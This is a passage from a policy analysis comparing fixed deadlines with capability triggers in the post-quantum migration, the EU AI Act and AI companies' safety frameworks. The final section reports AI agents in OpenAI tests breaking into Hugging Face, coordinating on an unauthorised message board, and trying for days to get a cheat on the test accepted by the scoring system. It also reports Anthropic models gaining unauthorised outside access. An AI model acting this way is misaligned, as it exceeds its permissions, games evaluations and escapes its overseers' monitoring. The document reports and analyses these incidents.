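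*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, divides the federal transition into five phases and leaves the remaining systems until 2035. Some press reports wrongly said the order had brought the whole transition forward to 2030.

NIST issued its final timetable on 27 October. The timetable keeps the draft's years but deprecates all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030, including the stronger keys that the draft had not restricted until 2035. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) adds that the five years after 2030 are for lower-risk systems that are hard to change.

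The table shows the main schedules as they stood in December 2026. Britain's and the EU's date from 2025.

| Who set it | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| White House | Most important federal systems | Key agreement by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 |
| White House budget office | Other civilian federal systems | 2035 |
| NIST | Vulnerable algorithms in its standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
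| NSA | National security systems | New purchases from January 2027, incompatible older systems phased out by 2030 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | British organisations | Planning by 2028, priority systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 |
| EU roadmap | Member states | Critical infrastructure by 2030, as many other systems as feasible by 2035 |

These calendars set fixed dates for preparing for an event whose date governments don't control. Most of them cover only *y*, the end of the migration. If an American agency uses the old encryption in December 2030 to send information that must stay secret for ten years, it is relying on no quantum computer being able to break that encryption before December 2040. Vought's memorandum says such a computer may appear in the coming decade.

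This supports an objection from Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, who told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late." *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that she also cited the traffic adversaries are already collecting. Her objection is strongest for long-lived secrets, and agencies can partly address it by moving those first instead of waiting for the deadline.

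An earlier date also does not ensure that anyone will meet it. The order depends on funding from Congress. Agencies had to submit their migration plans by late October 2026, and that month the Government Accountability Office found that they had not prepared adequately and had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November, partly to prepare for these risks, but Infobae notes that its funding depends on later budget decisions.

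### Reasons for doubt

No quantum computer can yet break this encryption. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest current machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experimenters have demonstrated at most about a hundred logical qubits. Google estimates that breaking the encryption would take more than 400 times as many physical qubits as the largest machine has, all working together at low error rates.

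The gap looks smaller for machines made of atoms. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, about half the number in Cain and colleagues' smaller designs. But they did not compute with that array, and the largest system that has run error-corrected operations used about 500 atoms. Cain and colleagues also assume an error-checking cycle of one millisecond, several times faster than in recent experiments. They acknowledge that combining the separate advances in one machine will take substantial work.

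Estimates also vary greatly with their assumptions. *Quantum Horizon* cites a 2022 calculation by Webber and others that breaking an elliptic-curve key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. At the other extreme, Babbush and colleagues discuss designs with fewer than 100,000, but these need connections between qubits that nobody has demonstrated in such devices. They think the larger, simpler machine is probably easier to build.

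Google and Oratomic both develop quantum computers, and may gain if people believe powerful ones are close. That is a good reason to be sceptical of company forecasts, such as Microsoft's expectation of a scalable machine by 2029, but a weaker reason to doubt the circuit designs, which other researchers can check or reproduce.

Gidney did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supported NIST's draft dates because, he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". This argument for hedging holds even if the early forecasts are wrong, provided the replacement encryption is safe. The best argument against hurrying is that it might not be.

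Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* recounts how two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in 2022. It took them 62 minutes and did not require a quantum computer. An organisation that had replaced its elliptic curves with SIKE alone would have been open to attack before quantum computers could break the curves it had replaced.

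The algorithms that NIST did adopt have had far more scrutiny, but doubts about them remain. Around the start of December 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Anthropic said that the method posed no practical threat but made the company somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. The cryptographer Christopher Peikert said it did not improve any attack on the standards themselves. The NSA still urged the operators of national security systems to migrate faster. Another cryptographer, Daniele Micciancio, noted that stopping the migration would leave companies with older methods such as RSA.

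The new algorithms also take more resources to run. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes. Vought's memorandum gives one or two kilobytes for an ML-DSA signature, enough to strain some networks, and tens of kilobytes for SLH-DSA, which is also slower. SLH-DSA is useful as a fallback because it relies on different mathematics from the other two standards.

### Making the next change easier

Organisations can protect themselves against both a sudden quantum advance and a flaw in the new algorithms by making their cryptography easy to replace, which engineers call *cryptographic agility*. In many older systems, the algorithm is written into the program, so changing it means rewriting, testing and reinstalling the software. In an agile system, the program reads the choice of algorithm from a settings file and calls a library that supports several, so an administrator can switch a running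 service without a new release.

Agility is a robust measure because it helps an organisation finish migrating sooner if a quantum computer comes early. It is useful even if one never comes, since the organisation can still respond when someone breaks an algorithm without a quantum computer or invents a better one. Agility also preserves option value without requiring delay, because an organisation can adopt ML-KEM now and replace it later. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*, NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM and is evaluating nine more signature algorithms.

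An organisation first inventories where it uses cryptography and which data must stay secret longest. This work is slow, but the organisation needs it whichever algorithm it eventually chooses. The inventory also gives managers the values of *x* and *y* they need to apply Mosca's inequality.

Another safeguard is to use an old and a new algorithm together. In a *hybrid* key exchange, two computers agree on one secret by each method and combine the two secrets into a single key. If engineers implement it properly, an attacker has to break both methods. An organisation that had paired SIKE with elliptic curves would have been no worse off after SIKE failed than before it migrated. But a hybrid needs more computing power and gives engineers more chances to make mistakes, and Vought's memorandum calls it an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

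If agility lets two computers negotiate which algorithm to use, an attacker may trick them into choosing a weak one, so administrators must be able to switch off the old algorithms. Agility also cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded, or help a device whose software nobody can change. Vought told agencies to identify systems that cannot run the new algorithms, even in a hybrid, and to prioritize replacing them or shutting them down.

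## The European Union's AI Act and its moving timetable

Most current deadlines for replacing encryption were set after NIST had published replacement algorithms, but the European Union set its dates for regulating artificial intelligence before anyone had written the technical standards companies would need. In July 2026, six days before the most demanding rules were due to take effect, the EU postponed them by sixteen months.

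### From uses to models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for *high-risk* ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Developers would have to test and document a high-risk system and design it so that people could oversee it. Most of the rules would apply two years after the law entered into force.

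This approach works well for a system with one purpose. A general-purpose model can write a poem or rank job applicants, depending on what its user asks, so its developer may not know whether it will count as high-risk. Negotiators dealt with the problem in stages.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by the Council's presidency | Outside the law unless someone gives it a regulated use |
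| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties where a system could have high-risk uses, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models", with extra ones for models that generate text or images |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and further duties for the most powerful |

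OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws, adopted its position six days later, so it had drafted its rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the Parliament's text of June 2023, which had a separate article on the models behind such products.

The last stage of negotiations was the most hurried. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise the next month, in a final session spread over three days. The Act requires all providers of these models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the most serious dangers and report serious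 incidents. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that threshold by itself, but moving the Act's main dates requires a new law.

### The original calendar

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the Act's article on when its rules apply, gives most of the original dates. The table compares them with the dates after the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026.

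| Duties | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | – | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking by existing systems |
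| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's preamble explains the order. The bans came first because lawmakers considered those uses unacceptable. The rules on national authorities and on the bodies that certify high-risk systems took effect a year before most of the high-risk requirements, so that both would be ready to apply them. Duties for general-purpose models also came early because the technology was advancing and spreading quickly, but for a year the Commission could not fine anyone who broke them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

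This sequence made sense because the high-risk rules depended on the earlier steps. But the calendar included no way to adjust the dates if one of those steps finished late.

### Late standards and late authorities

A *harmonised standard* turns a broad legal requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into tests and procedures. The law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirement. Without a standard, a company has to devise its own method and risk a regulator rejecting it.

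In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies fifteen months to apply them. In late 2025 the responsible committee indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. That would have been four months after the main high-risk rules took effect.

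The Commission was late as well. The Act required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but in November Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to a draft. Many national governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

These delays were the official reason for the postponement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concluded that the missing standards, guidance and authorities would raise costs too much to keep the original date. It did not claim that high-risk AI had become less dangerous or that the requirements were wrong.

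The fixed date had given the standards committee a target, but companies would have been hurt most if the committee missed it. The Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards were late, but these were not available in time either.

### The trigger that lawmakers removed

The European Commission first proposed to replace the start dates for the high-risk rules with a trigger, somewhat as the Thames plan ties building work to water levels. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, the Commission would have decided when enough standards or other support existed. The rules would have applied to high-risk uses six months after that decision and to regulated products twelve months after it. If the Commission had not decided in time, the rules would have applied anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

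Two days later, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) pointed out that the uncertain timing could complicate matters for companies. Nobody knew when the Commission would decide, or whether the proposal would become law before August 2026, so William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's briefing, advised companies to keep preparing for the high-risk rules.

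With six months' notice, a bank that needs a year to test and document its credit-scoring system would have to begin six months before the signal, on a date it could only guess. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, because the support it had to assess included its own guidelines.

Lawmakers dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates. This gave companies certainty, but the public may have to wait longer for the rules to apply. If the standards had been ready in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed it immediately, the trigger would have started the two sets of rules in June and December 2027. Under the fixed dates, they start in December 2027 and August 2028, six and eight months later.

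That early start began to look unlikely. In October 2026, Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant and university lecturer in Estonia, said that the standards were still taking a long time and that member states were still setting up their authorities (Report, *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026). Legal 500 noted that Germany had established its enforcement framework by November.

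The new dates will therefore work only if the supporting material arrives on time. If the standards slip to the middle of 2027, companies will have about six months to apply them, no more than the rejected trigger would have guaranteed. Lawmakers told the Commission to have the support in place "in due time" but set no penalty for lateness. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sensibly warns companies not to plan on another extension. But after one postponement some companies will doubt the new dates, and those that wait for another may be unready when the rules apply, which would put them in breach of the law.

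### Who wanted the delay

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause and complained that the rules would take effect without common standards. The following month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one less than five months later.

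Banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The Commission had estimated that its proposals would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million, but this estimate covered the whole package, including simpler paperwork for medium-sized companies, so it does not show how much the delay alone would save.

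An executive at SambaNova argued in TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* that large banks, insurers and hospitals were already managing AI carefully. SambaNova sells AI hardware to such organisations, and the article gives examples but no survey data. If he is right, the delay mainly helps companies that had prepared less.

Critics attacked the Omnibus from opposite directions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time, and that companies would face the same excessive requirements in 2027. More than a hundred civil society groups had warned in November 2025 that the wider package of digital reforms would weaken protection of fundamental rights.

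The European Commission expected that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change which systems the Act covered or what requirements they had to meet. This reasoning does not account for an exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. Those systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the rules begin can go on selling others of the same design afterwards.

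Under the original calendar, a company that first sold a recruitment system in January 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start. Under the new one, it can keep selling the system after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design stays much the same. The postponement therefore exempts another sixteen months' worth of new systems and gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Frequent redesigns will limit the effect, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

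The Omnibus also tightened some rules. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems six more months to start marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers allowed four. They also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which took effect less than five months after they signed the law. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft on the day it took effect, with comments open until January 2027.

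The EU had delayed the high-risk rules partly because guidance was missing, so it did not treat missing guidance consistently. The difference is defensible, because a company can understand a narrow ban without much help, and lawmakers considered the harm urgent.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

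The Commission soon had reason to use its new powers. In July 2026, three weeks before they took effect, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) says that more than 700 agents were involved and that Anthropic had reported similar incidents in its own tests.

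On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

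The Commission's next steps were more cautious. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that the Commission had opened an investigation into the two companies, but described only requests for information. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other outlets that such requests always come first and that investigations were still possible. She had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred in Europe. The companies must report serious incidents, but she said the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined any provider.

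It is also unclear how far the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply while a model is in testing but does once the model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge that reading in court. The Act's enforcement date was nearly right, but lawmakers had mostly been thinking of harm from AI that companies had already released.

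### Both slow and rushed

Just before the Act became law, a Finnish research team asked specialists whether it would last. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes their *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds designed to find where experts disagree. An ordinary Delphi study seeks consensus. The team invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with twelve taking part in both, so the panel had 29 members. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. Two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

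In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. They were much less sure whether the Act's approach would suit increasingly capable general-purpose systems: about a third thought it would, about a quarter thought it would not, and 43% chose the middle of the scale.

One expert commented that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and too early. The researchers did not ask the panel about this view. Another comment raised the opposite worry, that if governments wait until a technology is widespread, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change.

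Parts of the AI Act developed at different speeds. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, but negotiators finalized the rules for general-purpose models in the last six months of negotiation. Those rules still took effect on time, while the high-risk rules, which negotiators had discussed from the beginning, were delayed.

The most likely explanation is the amount of work that remained after the Act became law. Relatively few developers make general-purpose models, and one office supervises them. Those developers could follow a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, about two months late. The high-risk rules needed a full set of standards and authorities in 27 countries, and far more companies had to prepare for them. More time to draft the Act would have done little to shorten this work, though starting on the standards earlier might have.

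The panel also thought implementation mattered most. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the regulation up to date, 84% rated enough money and staff for enforcement as important, more than for any other measure. Only 55% rated developing standards with industry as important. In another question, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards and codes of practice. Only one member in that round came from industry, so the panel may have been harder on self-regulation than a balanced group would have been. This imbalance is less of a concern for the finding on enforcement, since companies also benefit from authorities that are ready to answer their questions.

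Ojanen and colleagues feared that the Omnibus, then still a proposal, might remove some tools for enforcing the Act. The final law gave the AI Office more tools, including the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties in cases involving certain AI systems. But the office cannot use them to enforce the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

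## AI companies' promises to act at capability thresholds

While European lawmakers were setting dates for their AI rules, the leading AI companies promised to act when their models reached certain capabilities, whenever that happened. A company would name a dangerous ability, test new models for it, and add safeguards or stop work if a model had it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

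### How an if-then commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form of these promises: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs more time to build them. The *capability threshold*, which he calls a tripwire, is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

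His main example is a model that could advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no specialist knowledge. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer could then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from the version it releases. It would also have to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that could not do both should neither release the model nor store it.

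Nobody can run the most direct test, which would mean asking amateurs to make a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, including laboratory trials with harmless organisms and trials in which a human expert plays the part of the model. Most companies use quick tests of knowledge, which are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably cannot guide an amateur through months of laboratory work, but one that does well may not be able to either.

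OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. The table gives those for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls during development, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
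| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

### Why the promise still needs a forecast

Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about when dangerous AI would arrive could still agree on a commitment to act at capability thresholds. Those who expected dangerous AI soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who thought it would never arrive would expect the company to do little more than run tests.

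The company still has to forecast to prepare. Karnofsky expected companies to estimate how many years away a dangerous ability was and to hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the purposes of its first framework. A company that waits for the test result is assuming that the test will give it enough warning to build the safeguards. It can gain time by acting when tests show that a model is close to the threshold.

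Suppose a company's models become able to pass a test twelve months before they reach a dangerous ability. The company runs the test every six months, needs four months to confirm a result and takes nine months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, the models become able to pass the day after a test. The company then sees the result in month six, confirms it in month ten and finishes the safeguards in month nineteen, seven months after the dangerous ability appeared.

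The company can still keep its promise by pausing development for seven months. Whenever the warning might be shorter than the lead time, the method therefore depends on the promise to pause. If AI progress doubles in speed, the same test gives only six months' warning and the pause has to last thirteen months. A fixed trigger height on the Thames also gives planners less warning when the sea rises faster, but they cannot pause the rise while they finish preparing.

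Karnofsky warned in September 2024 that if extremely dangerous abilities appeared within a few years, these commitments might not be developed enough to contain them. He thought the practices might be ready for formal standards in about two years. OpenAI announced its first Critical model almost exactly two years after his warning.

### Test results that settled little

In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) called its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such studies finish.

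When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it added safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025 it began applying its third level of protection, ASL-3, to some models. These safeguards include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The precaution worked as intended inside the company. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure itself.

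A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company revised its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. After the change, reaching the threshold would lead to more tests and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the ability did not require ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered.

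This may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from its promise. *Retroactive if-then commitments* suggests asking what conditions people would have written a few years earlier. Its list for 2020 includes an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, and that companies should therefore pause. The argument depends on conditions chosen with hindsight and worded loosely enough for a laboratory demonstration to satisfy them. It is still a reasonable challenge to any company that becomes less alarmed by each threshold as its models approach it.

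OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, and the wording of OpenAI's framework caused a dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting the required safeguards against *misalignment*, or behaviour that goes against what the developer intends. OpenAI replied that a High model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test of such independence.

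The framework's cybersecurity entry mentions long-range autonomy only in describing the risk. Its safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. A separate entry on long-range autonomy proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High or Critical in any category. OpenAI could cite that entry as a link between autonomy and these safeguards, but the entry does not cancel the cybersecurity requirement. The critics' reading was therefore closer to the text, at least for use inside the company. The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 had required large AI developers since January to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law lets companies write and change their own frameworks, so it can make a company follow its thresholds but does not ensure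 that the thresholds are good.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment as a general rule. The company said that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

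Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements at higher levels. It had defined ASL-3 in detail but left most of ASL-4 and everything above it for later. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that the strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. No company could build such protection within a few months of a test result.

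The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the speed of AI research. When Anthropic has a significant lead over every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it no longer has that lead. When all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay if it needs time to match them. Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation it had in mind when it changed the policy.

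In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, to be used if a developer that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause, which applies if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

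Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any company's safety promises. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced this change openly. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected the disadvantage to be too great.

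Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". It also promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so it now relies partly on a calendar. The reports give outsiders a scheduled chance to examine Anthropic's reasoning, but they do not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July, and version 3.4 still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

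### From High to Critical in seven months

The table lists the main events at OpenAI in 2026 and what prompted each of them.

| Date | Event | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | First launch treated as High in cybersecurity | Threshold |
| July | Its agents break into Hugging Face during a test, and it then pauses some work | Incident |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical, and restricts work on the model | Threshold |
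| 18 August | It discloses a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run | New security requirements in place |
| 1 September | It names Astra its first Critical model and judges the safeguards sufficient for release | Threshold |
| Late September | It pauses training of its latest models again | Incidents |

OpenAI allowed outside researchers to study the July break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board. They had quickly found a way to cheat on the test and then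 spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classed any earlier model as Critical, so the most serious known incident came from models below the company's highest threshold. The framework's misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use were meant for dangers like this one, so the earlier dispute concerned substance as well as wording. However, nobody has shown that applying the safeguards more strictly from February would have stopped the agents.

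OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that retrospective tests suggested the protections already used on its public products would have been enough to prevent the break-in. It had not applied all its protections to its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and evaluation run in which models used tools.

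After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted the runs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. It extended its monitoring and isolated its research systems more strictly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

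OpenAI had very little time to act on Astra's test results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company had run the decisive evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The company introduced stricter controls and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

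OpenAI judged the safeguards ready for release 25 days later. It moved this quickly partly because it had been strengthening its protections against misuse since the first High launch in February. Its useful warning was therefore closer to six months than to a few days.

The main evidence that the safeguards were adequate also came from OpenAI. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

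The framework requires a halt when a model is Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards adequate on the same day, so the halt requirement never officially applied. OpenAI was right to act on suspicion in August, before it had proof, because a buffer exists for that purpose. But it decided both when to label the model Critical and when the safeguards were adequate, and a company that controls both decisions can avoid the halt, its strictest obligation, by delaying the label.

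Later in September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes similar trouble at Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which the company had accidentally connected them to the internet. On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if its safeguards were followed. On 31 August it disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, although by then no general pledge required it to do so.

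### Whether a calendar would have done better

OpenAI acted in August 2026 because of its capability thresholds. A fixed review schedule probably would not have led it to act then. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical in April 2025. If it had instead reviewed its safeguards every April, the 2026 review would have come four months before Astra's test results and the next one eight months after them.

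A deadline would have helped OpenAI with the preparation it put off. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it gave no date. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The article also said that most of the framework dated back to 2023, although OpenAI had revised it substantially in 2025. If OpenAI had set a deadline of six months after the first High launch, the new version would have been due on 5 August, two days before the company announced that Astra might be Critical.

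Companies did better at the lower thresholds. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place before it was certain it needed them. In June 2025, OpenAI published its plans for High biological ability as its models approached that level. Both companies had defined the necessary safeguards in advance and could build them at a cost they accepted. They postponed more of the planning for the higher thresholds, although those safeguards are harder to build.

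The thresholds neither prevented nor detected the July incident. OpenAI had been watching for a more capable model, but the harm came from an existing level of ability in a place the company had not fully monitored. The incident then led to some of the year's clearest pauses, although OpenAI had not named such an event in advance as a reason to stop. An incident is a poor trigger because someone has already been harmed by the time it prompts a pause, but it is much easier to recognise than the level of a model's biological knowledge.

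Smaller incidents could serve as an earlier signal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. A company with such a log could specify what number or type of incidents would stop a training run. The company would then have a reason not to look too carefully for incidents, so outside access would be important.

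### Slowing the change instead

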